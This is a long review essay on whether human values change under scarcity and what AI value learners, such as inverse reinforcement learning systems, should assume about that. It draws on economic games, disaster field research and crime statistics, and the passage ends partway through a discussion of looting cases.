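# Are Human Values Stable Under Scarcity, and What Should Value Learners Assume?

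## The question, and the terms it needs

Scarcity changes what people share, whom they help and which rules they keep, whether it comes from a failed harvest, a flood or a lost wage. Sociologists, economists and psychologists have studied these changes for decades. Their evidence bears on the harder question of whether people in hardship come to value different things or value the same things in worse circumstances. This question matters for value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people value from their choices, judgements or other behaviour. A value learner has to assume something about how far people's behaviour in one set of conditions reveals what they would want in another.

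### Two pictures of crisis

According to an old and popular view, social order is thin. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this view in *Leviathan*, where he argued that people with no common power to keep them in awe live in a war "of every man against every man", with no industry, farming or arts. Hobbes thought the cause was the lack of a common power. In popular versions the cause is scarcity, and a week without food and electricity would be enough to reveal people's underlying selfishness. The primatologist Frans de Waal, who rejected this view, named it "veneer theory".

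The opposite view is that hardship brings out solidarity. Third Bit's *In a Crisis* (2026) summarises the version that the writer Rebecca Solnit popularised, in which ordinary people in a disaster are mostly calm and generous, while officials who expect savagery militarise the relief effort and shoot people for taking food. Solnit calls the officials' reaction "elite panic". Many field researchers lean towards Solnit's view, including the sociologist Quarantelli in *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, though Social Science Space's *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID* adds that solidarity does not appear in every emergency or in every person.

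Both pictures assume, perhaps wrongly, that pressure reveals what people are really like. A man who takes food from a shop and a man who carries strangers out of the water may care about other people equally and differ only in what they had to eat that day.

### What a value learner does

Value learning usually represents what a person values as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person values more. Such a rule is hard to write by hand. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes the main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

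Suppose a system has records of a woman shopping, cooking and giving food away. It starts with many candidate reward functions, some of which put a heavy weight on her own dinner and others on her neighbour's. For each candidate, it predicts what a person with those values would do. This requires an assumption about how people choose, usually that they pick roughly the best option available. The system then favours the candidates whose predictions match the records. Chatbot developers use a similar method. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and often fit a reward function to those choices.

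Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that behaviour never determines the reward function exactly. A reward function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, since no act is then worse than another. The inferred reward also depends heavily on what the system assumes about how people choose. They give the example of a viewer who samples many genres of film before finding out that thrillers are the ones they enjoy. A system that treated each early choice as a settled taste would misjudge what the viewer likes.

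According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rewards that such methods learn generally have no explicit link to specific human values. A system might predict very well that the woman gives away rice on Fridays without representing whether she does it out of kindness, duty or fear of gossip. This hardly matters while her circumstances stay the same, but once they change, the three motives can lead to different acts.

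Researchers have mostly left the matter open. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 highly cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers never said what values are, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is less reliable, because the annotators agreed on that item only 51% of the time and the category included papers that did not explain how values change. A more reliable finding is that 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. In one exception, which Smart and colleagues quote, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) wrote that their method fitted the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

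People who rate chatbot answers are seldom living through a flood or famine, but a value learner trained on their judgements must still predict what people want in a flood. It will overestimate cooperation if social order breaks down easily under hardship, and underestimate it if hardship brings out solidarity. In the second case, a system helping to plan relief might recommend guards where volunteers were needed.

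### Five things that can change

Suppose a woman has given her elderly neighbour a bag of rice every week for years, and then one week she stops. Any one of at least five different changes could alone have made her stop.

The woman's values may have changed. In the simplest version of the case, she no longer cares whether her neighbour eats. Values are what a person cares about and how much. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes them from preferences, which depend on how a person currently understands the options. Most research on scarcity concerns values known as social preferences. According to *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a person has these if their satisfaction depends on somebody else's material payoff as well as their own. People who put a positive weight on the other person's payoff will give up some of their own to help, and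 people who put a negative weight on it will give up some to hurt. The weight can also differ by group, as in parochialism, which means favouring one's own group over outsiders.

The weight might change with her condition. Perhaps she cares less about the neighbour whenever she is hungry, and as much as ever after a meal. If this follows a fixed rule, her values are state-dependent, and whether they have changed at all is partly a matter of definition.

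Or she may face a new constraint, meaning anything that limits her options, such as income, time or danger. Her employer has cut her hours, and any rice she gives away would now come out of her children's dinner. She cares about the neighbour as much as before, but giving is a greater sacrifice because the marginal utility of a bag of rice (the benefit from having one more) is higher when she has one bag than when she has ten. The neighbour may be hungrier too. Bartoš notes in *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms* that scarcity increases both the giver's sacrifice and the receiver's need, so we can't predict from theory alone whether sharing will fall or rise.

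The ultimatum game, a standard experiment, shows how much behavior can change while values stay the same. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Responders typically end up with about 40%. When several responders compete for the same offer, proposers offer much less and responders reject far fewer unequal splits, so everybody looks more selfish. Yet Fehr and Charness argue that simple models with fixed social preferences explain much of both results. A responder who hates an unfair split achieves nothing by rejecting it if a rival will accept it.

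The woman may instead have changed her beliefs about the dangers ahead or about other people. She may have heard a rumour that the shops will close for a month, or heard that the neighbour's son now brings food. Beliefs about others can lead people to do harm even when they have no wish to harm anyone. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review an experiment by Simunovic and colleagues in which participants could make a pre-emptive strike against a partner. About half did so when the partner could strike too, compared with 4% when the partner could not. Fear accounts for most of that gap, but an observer who saw only the strikes could easily have attributed them to malice.

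A fourth possibility is that the norm has changed. Norms are shared rules about what people ought to do, and people support them by expecting others to follow them. Norm enforcement is when people punish or shame those who break the rules, even when they lose something by doing so. Bartoš lists gossip, ostracism and physical coercion among its forms. Perhaps the woman gave because the whole street gave and everyone noticed who did not. This year nobody else gives, and her neighbors wouldn't remark on it if she stopped.

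Finally, she may have lost some of her capacity to think clearly, that is, to concentrate, remember and weigh a choice. She lies awake worrying about the rent and forgets that it is Friday. Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, describe how scarcity fixes people's attention on what they lack and burdens them with worry. People short of money, for instance, may look only at an item's price and miss the discount. They do not think this makes people selfish in general, because tired people fall back on habit and some people's habits are generous.

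To an onlooker, these five changes look identical, but they respond differently when circumstances change. Restoring the woman's wages would bring back the rice if the constraint was the cause, but not if she had stopped caring. Correcting the rumour would help only if the cause was her belief. Real cases tend to be messier, since one hardship can act in several ways at once. *When resources run short*, an experimental study of people who pay to punish unfairness, offers both the cost of punishing and a narrowed focus of attention as reasons why scarcity made its participants punish less.

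Norms and values are also hard to separate. A woman who began giving because her neighbors expected it may now feel guilty if she doesn't. Fehr and Charness list the relation between social norms and social preferences as an open question in their field. A rough test is whether she would still give if nobody could ever find out.

### Games that separate the explanations

Economists run that test with a small set of games played for real money. Players usually meet once and stay anonymous, so they have no reason to hope for a returned favour or worry about their reputation. The rules below follow Fehr and Charness, but the payoffs for the public goods and joy-of-destruction games come from *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013), a study of livestock herders in Namibia.

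| Game | Moves and payoffs | What a purely self-interested player does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player receives a sum, say 10, and gives any part of it to a passive recipient. A gift of 2 leaves them with 8 and 2. | Gives nothing |
| Trust | A and B start with equal sums. A sends any part to B, the experimenter increases the amount sent, and B returns as much or as little as B likes. | B returns nothing, so A sends nothing |
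| Public goods | Three players hold 10 each. Every 1 that a player pays into a common pot yields 0.5 to each of the three. All end with 15 if all pay in everything, and with 10 if nobody pays. | Pays in nothing |
| Third-party punishment | C watches A play a dictator game with B, and can spend some of C's own money to punish A. | C spends nothing |
| Joy-of-destruction | Two players hold 10 each, and each can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's money. They end with 10 each if neither does, 4 each if both do, and 9 and 5 if only one does. | Destroys nothing |

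The dictator game comes closest to measuring social preferences alone, because the recipient cannot respond to the dictator's choice. Dictators typically give away around 20%. In the trust game, the first player's decision depends on both goodwill and a guess about what the second player will do. In the public goods game, a player may hold back only because they expect the others to. Third-party punishment measures norm enforcement, since the third party gains nothing by punishing.

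Results from the joy-of-destruction game need the most careful interpretation. Abbink and Sadrieh designed the game to isolate pleasure in harming others, but Jeon and Mago show that other factors also affect players' choices. In the original experiment, players destroyed their partner's money 8.5% of the time when the partner would know who had done it, and nearly 40% of the time when the loss could have been due to chance. In a later version, more than half of those who destroyed money expected their partner to do the same to them. Experiments in which only one player can destroy money have found rates from almost zero to about 15%, so malice seems to exist in some groups but to explain only part of the destruction seen in the game.

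Games have limits too. Fehr and Charness concede that anonymity removes important parts of social life, and people in trouble mostly ask relatives and neighbours for help. Fixed stakes also don't fully remove the constraint, because the same 10 dollars is worth more to a player who has not eaten.

### Kinds of scarcity

Civai and colleagues define scarcity as the feeling of not having enough of what one needs. *Scarcity and Cooperation* also treats scarcity as relative to need, and it distinguishes an objective shortage from the perception of one. For example, an experimenter can make a student feel poor for ten minutes without creating an objective shortage.

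Duration matters because some of the five changes are slow. An earthquake is a shock, a sudden loss or threat, and what people do in the first hour can hardly reflect a gradual shift in norms. A lean season, the months before harvest when food and money run short, returns every year, so farmers can see it coming. Other shortages last for decades, which gives norms and habits time to adapt. In the poorer of the two Namibian areas that Prediger and colleagues compared, the land yielded under 100 kilograms of plant growth per hectare in nearly every year from 1985 to 2007, while the better area yielded 400 to 800.

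It also matters whether scarcity affects one household or the whole community. If one farmer's ox dies, the neighbours can help, but when the rains fail for everyone, more people need help and fewer can give it. Many real hardships combine the two. Bartoš describes the Afghan lean season as a shock to the whole community, accompanied by many individual misfortunes such as illness.

Scarcity also varies in severity. In a mild shortage, people who share give up some comfort. In an extreme one, Bartoš observes, even an equal division might leave everybody with less than they need to survive, so enforcing the rule of sharing would save nobody. A refusal to share under those conditions is weak evidence about how much a person cares for others.

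The effect of scarcity can depend on which good is scarce. Civai and colleagues cite a study of the COVID-19 lockdowns in which people who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less, while those who mainly missed company cooperated more. Their explanation is that cooperating helped to restore company but not freedom.

The two pictures of crisis may conflict partly because they draw on different kinds of crisis. Accounts of solidarity draw heavily on earthquakes, floods and bombings, which strike a whole community at once and often bring outside help within days. Accounts of collapse draw on famines, in which the shortage lasts for months and people who share their food can die as a result.

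## Field studies of communities after disasters

Most of the evidence that disasters bring out solidarity comes from sociologists who travelled to affected towns and asked people what they had done. Samuel Prince, a clergyman in Halifax, Nova Scotia, wrote the first study of this kind after a munitions ship exploded in the city's harbour in December 1917 and killed nearly 2,000 people. In that study, his doctoral thesis *Catastrophe and Social Change* (1920), he argued that a catastrophe unsettles a community's customs and so speeds up social change.

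Systematic work began only after the Second World War, when the US military paid a few university teams to find out how civilians would behave under extreme stress. Van Brown and Vollman (2026), in *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster*, write that military officials expected panic, aggression or paralysis. Most of the early studies described survivors who helped each other and adapted quickly. Charles Fritz, who worked on the University of Chicago's studies in the early 1950s, argued that survivors often form a temporary community that supports its members better than ordinary life does.

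The sociologists Enrico Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, and it later moved to the University of Delaware. Its researchers try to reach a disaster early, before memories blur and officials throw away their notes. *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Barsky, Trainor and Torres, 2006) describes one such trip. Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and eight researchers from the Center worked there from 20 to 30 September. Three of them concentrated on Louisiana, where they held 64 interviews with evacuees, volunteers and officials. They picked people likely to know something and asked them to suggest others. They also took photographs and collected memos, maps and briefing papers. This method produces a lot of detail quickly, but it can't show what share of a population helped,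 because the sample isn't random.

### Panic, desertion and helplessness

The Center's best-known finding is that panic is rare. Its researchers studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance, according to Auf der Heide's *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*.

Disaster researchers use "panic" for irrational flight with complete disregard for others, so running from a fire because it is dangerous doesn't count. They expect panic only when people fear being trapped in a confined space, the exits are closing, flight seems the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. This narrow definition almost guarantees that panic will be rare, since it excludes even someone who pushes past a stranger for a sensible reason.

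Studies that recorded what people did are more informative than counts of panic. Auf der Heide cites P. G. Wood's survey of more than 2,000 people caught up in 952 building fires. About 5% did something that increased their danger, but Wood found no evidence of antisocial behaviour. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92% of the families who evacuated left together. Officials have more often had trouble getting people to leave. An estimated three million people refused to evacuate before Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

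When the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky caught fire in 1977, patrons mostly left in an orderly way, even through thick smoke, according to investigators from the National Fire Protection Association. British newspapers had blamed panic for the deaths. In a survey of survivors, 76% of patrons reported that staff had helped them get out. The staff had no fire training, yet they stayed to guide people out, and some went back in for others.

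Their conduct is also evidence against the expectation that workers desert their posts in a disaster. So is the conduct of American doctors and nurses in the 1918 influenza pandemic, who kept treating patients while their colleagues fell ill. About 1,500 nurses volunteered before the Red Cross had set aside money to pay them. But these are individual cases, and neither shows what share of workers stayed.

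The evidence against widespread helplessness is stronger. An older theory held that disasters leave most victims in a stunned, childlike state called the "disaster syndrome". Auf der Heide reports that only a small proportion react this way, usually briefly. After a tornado hit Wichita Falls, Texas, in 1979, 59% of the uninjured victims whom researchers interviewed had helped somebody else within minutes. Only 13% of those rescued recognised their rescuer as a member of an emergency organisation. After the Tangshan earthquake of 1976, which killed about 250,000 people in China, survivors who had freed themselves carried out an estimated 80% of the rescues of others.

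Rescues by neighbours reflect proximity as well as kindness. Researchers interviewed 43 people whom a gas explosion had buried alive in Guadalajara, Mexico, in 1992. Relatives, neighbours and other people nearby had dug out all 43 within two hours. Professional teams arrived later and found mostly bodies. The researchers could interview only survivors, so the study leaves out anyone who died because neighbours dug too slowly or not at all. The share of rescues by bystanders also varies, from 29% after a tornado in Cheyenne, Wyoming, to 67% in flash floods in Texas.

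Many rescuers worked in groups that had not existed the day before, which sociologists call emergent groups. When the 1989 San Francisco Bay earthquake brought down a raised motorway in Oakland, hundreds of residents and passers-by climbed the wreckage with ropes and makeshift ladders. Contractors brought generators and lights without asking for receipts. These groups could be inefficient. A searcher in Michigan in 1953 described moving a heap of timber to look underneath, after which the next team pushed it back to look where he had put it. New York's service organisations had a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *A Need to Help*, more volunteers came than they could handle.

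### Hurricane Katrina and the London bombings

Katrina was a harder test than most of these events because the flood covered much of a city with deep poverty, and many residents waited days for outside help. In *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006) studied the first three weeks in Louisiana. They concluded that prosocial behaviour was by far the main response, despite news reports of massive disorder, and that most of the improvised efforts helped.

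The study's systematic analysis covered five settings: hotels, hospitals, neighbourhood groups, rescue teams and the office where government agencies coordinated relief. One would expect to find organised help in groups like these. The study is therefore good evidence that cooperation survived in New Orleans, but weaker evidence about how common it was among people who belonged to no group.

Some of the most useful evidence from Katrina is about acts that look selfish from outside. Evacuees quoted in *The Significance of Race and Class* described "taking" other people's boats. They first moved their own families to safety, then went back repeatedly for friends and neighbours, using what they knew of the area to find elderly people. Many of those who told Barsky and colleagues that they had taken goods, or knew someone who had, said the goods were shared. But the witnesses disagreed sharply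 about whether most people took necessities or luxuries. An observer who saw only someone taking a boat would have learned almost nothing about how much that person cared for others.

In New Orleans many people helped those they already knew, so they may have expected something in return. That is less likely to explain the help given after the bombings of 7 July 2005 in London, which hit three underground trains and a bus. The commuters were mostly strangers and had little reason to think they would ever meet again. Drury, Cocking and Reicher, in *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, analysed accounts from over 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Selfish acts were rare and mutual help was more common, although people believed they might still die. Survivors shared water, lifted the injured and tied tourniquets.

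### Why people help

Drury and his colleagues explain this conduct by a change in whom people count as "us". Hart, Stevenson and Kellezi (2026) describe the model in *Manchester stands united*. In this model, people in an emergency notice that the same danger threatens everyone around them. This common fate gives them a sense of being one group, and they come to believe the group has common goals. They then trust each other more, offer more help and accept help more readily, which lets strangers coordinate.

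The interviews support parts of this chain. In the London accounts, Drury and colleagues found that the sense of unity arose from the perceived danger and went together with helping. *The role of "zero-responders" during 7/7*, based on twelve interviews, also found that people could encourage others to cooperate only where both felt part of the same group. Drury, Cocking and Reicher tested the model more directly in *Everyone for themselves?* by comparing survivors of emergencies who had identified strongly with the crowd to those who had not. The study had only 21 participants and used the same interviews to assess both how people felt and how they acted. Survivors who received help may also have later remembered feeling closer to the crowd than they had at the time.

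Some shared identities predate the disaster. Hart and colleagues interviewed 18 residents of Greater Manchester about the 2017 bombing of a concert there. None had attended the concert or knew anyone seriously hurt. They already saw their city as diverse and tough, interpreted the attack in that light, and said this view had helped people cope together. The researchers tried and failed to recruit more white working-class residents, who might have described the city differently.

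The psychologist Jamil Zaki (2020) uses the term "catastrophe compassion" for the wider pattern of kindness in terrible circumstances. He accepts shared identity as one cause and adds emotional connection as another. People often hide their troubles for fear that others will judge them. A disaster makes it obvious that everyone is suffering, so they talk about their troubles, which brings them closer. People who shared their feelings more a week after the 2004 Madrid train bombings reported larger gains in solidarity and support seven weeks later.

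Need is also easier to see after a disaster. *In Search of Altruistic Community* (Kaniasty and Norris, 1995) points out that a sudden, visible disaster should prompt people to offer help without being asked. It also makes help easier to accept, since victims can see that others are in the same position and need not feel ashamed. For example, a man who would never ask for money to fix his roof may accept a tarpaulin when every roof on the street is damaged.

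Some researchers have also claimed that barriers of class and race disappear for a time after a disaster. Kaniasty and Norris's study counts against the strong version of this claim. A year after Hurricane Hugo struck the Carolinas in 1989, they interviewed 1,000 adults, 250 in each of four cities, two of which the storm had damaged. They asked about 16 kinds of help people might have received or given in the two months after the storm. Victims received and gave a great deal, and those with heavier losses received more. But Black victims received less than white victims with similar losses, and less educated victims received less than more educated ones. The poorer neighbourhoods in the study were mostly Black, and people there may have had less to give their neighbours, so these differences need not mean that helpers cared less about the victims who received less.

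Helping may also benefit the helper. Zaki reports that it raises happiness and reduces stress, and *Buffering the effects of bad news* cites research from the first COVID-19 lockdown that linked prosocial behaviour with well-being in eight samples from several countries. Survey results after disasters are more mixed. *University Students' Psychological Adjustment After Disasters* (Jaramillo, Janson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 666 students in places hit by American hurricanes and wildfires in 2017 and 2018. Students who felt that their community had pulled together had fewer trauma symptoms, but those who had exchanged more help had more symptoms. The most likely reason is that people in the worst trouble both needed and received more help. The survey combined giving and receiving into one score, so it cannot isolate the effect of giving.

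These explanations have different implications for values. Shared identity comes closest to a change in social preferences, because it increases the weight a person gives to strangers, at least for a while. Visible need changes what the helper believes about other people's situations. Relief from stress gives the helper a private benefit. People may also help more because they give up less by doing so. Auf der Heide notes that disasters close schools and businesses, which frees people to volunteer. A shopkeeper who clears rubble while the shop is closed may care about the neighbours no more than before.

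Differences in how much people help others may also persist into a crisis. Van Brown and Vollman surveyed 183 American college students during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who reported more acts such as giving blood or helping strangers before the pandemic also reported more helping during it. But the students recalled both periods in the same questionnaire, and the researchers counted staying at home as help, so the study is only weak evidence that these differences persist.

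### The decline of support

The early solidarity seldom lasts. Psychologists who follow survivors over time distinguish three meanings of "support". Received support is the help a person actually gets, perceived support is the belief that help would come if needed, and social embeddedness is the number and kind of a person's ties to others. According to *Mobilisation and Deterioration of Social Support Following Disasters* (2024), a review of this research, received support rises at once after many disasters, while perceived support and social ties slowly erode. People can therefore receive a lot of help and still feel more alone than before.

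Norris, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *Social support mobilization and deterioration after Mexico's 1999 flood*, list reasons why social support declines after a disaster. When friends and relatives all suffer at once, the need for help can exceed the supply, and people who had counted on help feel let down. Death, job loss and relocation take friends away. Survivors drop their social routines, and they want to talk about the disaster to people who are tired of hearing about it. Exhaustion and shortages lead to quarrels. In an earlier study of floods in Kentucky, a person's own losses mainly reduced the support they expected from relatives, while destruction across the county mainly reduced the support they expected from everyone else.

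Few of these causes require anyone to care less. The Mexican study gives a clear example. The 1999 flood and mudslides killed more than 400 people and destroyed the homes of at least 200,000. In the mountain city of Teziutlán, the authorities moved families from the ruined hillsides to a new settlement outside town. A bus ride back cost a quarter of a day's pay, which made visiting friends and family much more expensive. Residents reported less support than people in Villahermosa, the other city in the study, where the flood did great damage but did not force everybody to move.

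Norris and colleagues interviewed 666 people in the two cities six months after the flood, and then tried to interview them again at 12, 18 and 24 months. The gaps in support between the cities, between men and women, and between people with more and less schooling grew wider, although the researchers had expected support to return to normal within two years. They also found almost none of the early surge of help that had been described elsewhere. The first interviews came late enough to miss some of it, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the surge always happens.

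Skrodzka, Toruńczyk‐Ruiz and Wnuk (2026), in *Gained social identification and sense of shared experience after flood exposure*, surveyed 630 residents of the Polish region that flooded in September 2024, first about three months after the flood and again at about seven. Identification with flood-affected people fell between the two surveys, while the feeling of having shared an experience with them held steady. Half the participants dropped out before the second survey, and the study measured identification with a single question. If shared identity widens people's concern for strangers, its decline within months suggests that the wider concern is state-dependent. The study did not measure helping, so it cannot show whether helping declined too.

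For some people the effect may last longer. Zaki cites research on "altruism born of suffering", in which people who have lived through more adversity, such as illness, bereavement or crime, are more willing to help strangers. One proposed reason is that they have learned their help can make a difference, which would be a lasting change in belief.

### Elite panic

Officials often prepare for a public that behaves very differently from the people in these studies. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess described how people in power fear panic in others, can cause it, and can panic themselves. Solnit's account of "elite panic" builds on their work.

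Delaying a warning for fear of panic can kill people. Auf der Heide cites advice that staff should tell the occupants of a burning building as little as possible, and that in places of entertainment the band should keep playing. At the Beverly Hills Supper Club, almost everybody who died was in the Cabaret Room, where people were the last to hear of the fire. The comedians went on with their act even after the announcement, and some of the audience did not take the warning seriously. The room also held three times as many people as its exits could handle, so the delay was not the only cause of the deaths.

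Expecting crime leads to different mistakes. After Katrina, Zaki writes, lurid and inaccurate news stories led the authorities to send the National Guard to "take control" of New Orleans when they could have concentrated on relief. The Social Science Research Council essay *Finding and Framing Katrina* traces the coverage partly to reporters' assumptions, including that disorder was inevitable. Such fears can also keep residents in danger. One evacuee told Barsky and colleagues that he had refused to leave his flooded apartment because of news reports of looting, until the police forced him out. When Hurricane Elena threatened Florida in 1985, police at checkpoints turned away staff whom nursing homes had called back to help evacuate patients.

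These officials may have cared about the public as much as the volunteers did. Like the players who struck first in the experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, they may have done harm because of what they expected from others. Not all officials expect the worst. In one study that Zaki describes, police officers were less likely than the general public to believe that people turn selfish in emergencies. The term "elite panic" is also less precise than the research behind it. Sociologists who say a frightened crowd has panicked only if its flight is irrational should hesitate to use the same word for a fire chief's caution.

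### How far the findings reach

Almost all of this evidence depends on what survivors chose to tell. Kaniasty and Norris asked people about events from a year earlier, and Hart and colleagues held their interviews about two years after the Manchester bombing. People who abandoned a stranger have good reason to leave that out, and those who died could not be interviewed. According to Auf der Heide, some residents who had seen no panic or disorder credited the unusual courage of their own town. This makes the testimony more credible, because these residents believed that disasters usually cause panic and disorder but still reported seeing none.

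The first research teams contradicted what their military sponsors believed, which is a reason to trust them. Later researchers often set out to refute a myth, and this may have affected which stories they collected. Auf der Heide quotes a complaint that isolated anecdotes sustain the popular image of disaster, but he supports the opposite image partly with anecdotes, including the novelist Jack London's report of a calm and courteous San Francisco after the 1906 earthquake. He acknowledges exceptions, noting that communities may become less united in long-running disasters involving hazardous substances.

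Most of the field studies also come from rich countries, chiefly the United States. Norris and colleagues found that only 14% of published disaster studies concerned developing countries, although disasters strike there more often. In their preliminary interviews, survivors of several Mexican disasters described help, but many also reported conflicts, distrust of the authorities and abuses of aid.

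These field studies are limited as evidence about scarcity mainly because the areas surrounding the disaster usually stayed intact. A tornado can flatten a neighbourhood and leave shops open a few miles away. Many survivors faced danger and loss but no long shortage of food, and much of the generosity came from people outside the stricken area who had lost nothing. After the 1953 tornado in Waco, Texas, one of the relief workers' major tasks was to dispose of thousands of donated sandwiches before they went bad.

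## Records of looting, crime and survival

Police burglary figures and shipping lines' passenger lists are kept for reasons unrelated to disaster research. They avoid the main weakness of interviews because they can include burglaries the burglar would never admit to and passengers who died. But they mainly show what happened to property and people, with very little evidence of why.

### Crime rates after disasters

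Disaster sociologists have long held that crime falls in an emergency. Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, wrote that ordinary crime drops below its everyday rate and that a typical disaster may produce no looting. He limited the claim to industrialised Western societies and to the emergency itself. Large-scale fraud sometimes follows, when people file false damage claims or contractors fail to do the repairs they promised.

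Household surveys suggest that he played down looting somewhat. *Consumption insurance vs. criminal know how* (Sepúlveda and Ormeño, 2011) cites two that put the rate of looting in homes at 9% after tornadoes in Arkansas in 1952 and 8% after floods in Pennsylvania in 1972.

Jevtic, Gall and colleagues (2024) attribute the conflicting findings in this field to its focus on single disasters. In *Natural Disasters and Social Order* (2009), Zahran, Shelley and colleagues instead followed crime across Florida's counties over many years. According to García Hombrados's *The lasting effects of natural disasters on property crime* (2019), the study found less property and violent crime in years with a disaster, but more domestic violence. The study compared each county with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as one being poorer than another.

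*Longitudinal and Geographic Analysis of the Relationship Between Natural Disasters and Crime* (Prelog, 2012) covers about 3,000 counties in the continental United States from 1995 to 2008. Prelog scored each county's disasters each year by combining deaths, injuries, and damage to property and crops. Counties with higher scores had more homicide, robbery, burglary, larceny and car theft, but no more rape, aggravated assault or arson. The effect was very small, often a fraction of one percent, and it disappeared when Prelog controlled for the number of police in a smaller sample.

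The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Prelog also counted the disasters in each county, and found that for a given amount of total harm, counties with more disasters had less crime. He notes that Zahran's team measured disasters by counting them. A count gives a minor storm the same weight as a major hurricane, and minor storms are far more common. Both results would fit a pattern in which small disasters slightly lower crime and very large ones slightly raise it. Prelog suggests that people in places with frequent storms may also have learned to cope with them.

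Domestic violence may follow a different pattern from crime against strangers. *Natural disasters, violence and crime* (2018), a master's thesis on Chile's 2017 forest fires, found a substantial rise in domestic violence but no clear change in property crime or other violent crime. It also found suggestive evidence that lost farm income contributed to the rise. People in a town can therefore cooperate in public while some homes become more dangerous, which a researcher interviewing volunteers in the street could easily miss.

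Other studies have found that public crime rises too. *Do earthquakes increase or decrease crime?* used police data on the Mexican earthquakes of September 2017 and found that assault rose by 14% and vandalism by 8%. Crime can also move to neighbouring communities. ISRAEL21c's *Charity, not crime, rises when natural disaster strikes* describes a study of American disasters from 2004 to 2015, in which crime fell in the communities hit but often rose in those nearby. Charitable giving also fell in the damaged communities, where people may have had less to give, and rose in the neighbouring ones.

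### What police figures miss

Even in ordinary times, many crimes go unreported. García Hombrados estimates that victims in Chile do not report about half of home burglaries and robberies and three-quarters of larcenies. A disaster can make reporting much harder. During Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans's emergency operators had to leave their telephones as water rose around their building. When recorded crime falls after a disaster, some or all of the drop may be due to less reporting.

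Quarantelli's better answer to this objection was that surveys of people in stricken areas do not show them suddenly becoming victims of many crimes. He also argued that although the police stop enforcing some laws in an emergency, such as parking rules, this could hardly explain a fall in crimes of every kind. That argument is weak, because if nobody can reach the police, recorded crime of every kind will fall.

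Police records can also make crime appear to rise after a disaster when it hasn't. Prelog found more recorded crime in counties with more police, perhaps because more officers record more offences. Disasters often bring in extra officers. American police agencies send their figures to the FBI voluntarily, and the FBI estimates any that are missing. If a flooded police station sends nothing for a month, the estimate may make that month look normal.

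Crime rates also depend on how many people are present. Suppose a city of 100,000 people has 100 burglaries a month. A flood drives out 80,000 of them, and there are 40 burglaries the next month. Burglaries have fallen by 60%, but the rate per person still in the city has doubled. A researcher who calculates the rate with the old population will conclude that the city became safer.

Empty streets also give thieves more opportunities. García Hombrados describes a study which found that burglary and car theft in Houston rose just before and after Hurricane Rita but did not change around Hurricane Katrina. The authorities had ordered an evacuation only for Rita, which the researchers thought might explain the difference. If so, the larger number of empty houses could explain the increase without any change in thieves' values.

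Brief episodes are especially hard to find in these figures. Three days of looting may barely affect a yearly total, and the police may record a single offence when several hundred people empty a supermarket.

### Three cases of widespread looting

According to Quarantelli, local people loot openly and in groups during riots, with their neighbours' support. The little looting that occurs in most disasters is private, and the thieves are mostly outsiders whom the community condemns. He named Hurricane Hugo, which struck the Caribbean island of St Croix in September 1989, as one disaster in which looting followed the pattern of a riot.

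Hugo destroyed or damaged more than 90% of the island's buildings. The Harvard Crimson's *Pentagon Reports Looting in Hugo's Wake* described hundreds of heavily armed military police and FBI agents arriving to stop the looting. In a later essay for the *Natural Hazards Observer*, Quarantelli wrote that gangs had started the looting by taking consumer goods from shops. Other residents then joined in, and many eventually took basic supplies from food and hardware stores. He blamed the combination of great destruction, wide gaps between rich and poor, high everyday crime, and a corrupt and ineffective police force.

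New Orleans had several of the same conditions after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Some police officers abandoned their posts, reporters filmed others taking goods from a shop, and residents did not know when help would come. According to García Hombrados, most studies of the city and its surroundings found that burglary rose in the months after the storm while other property crime fell, and that rates returned to their earlier level within a year.

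The third case is the magnitude 8.8 earthquake that struck central and southern Chile on 27 February 2010. It cut off power for a few hours to three days. People looted in 33 municipalities, including Concepción, the country's second-largest urban area, where crowds looted supermarkets and shops. The government declared a curfew in the affected places and sent in the army, which stayed for almost a month. Dussaillant and Guzmán (2014), in *Trust via disasters*, connect the looting and violence to very low social capital, meaning the ties and trust that help people cooperate. The earthquake also increased trust less in places that started with very little social capital.

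All three cases involved poverty, overwhelmed or untrustworthy police, broken supply lines, and uncertainty about when those lines would reopen. But the cases were chosen because looting happened, so they cannot show how often the same conditions occur without it. The role of expected duration is the most speculative, since nobody recorded how long the looters thought the shortage would last.

A later disaster in the same islands allows a rough comparison. Two Category 5 hurricanes, Irma and Maria, hit the US Virgin Islands within two weeks in September 2017. Electricity and essential health services took two to three months to return, and federal help was slow. Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse interviewed 68 residents, business owners, police officers and officials two months after Maria. A third of the households believed there had been looting, because it had happened after earlier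 hurricanes, but none had been burgled or knew a neighbour who had.

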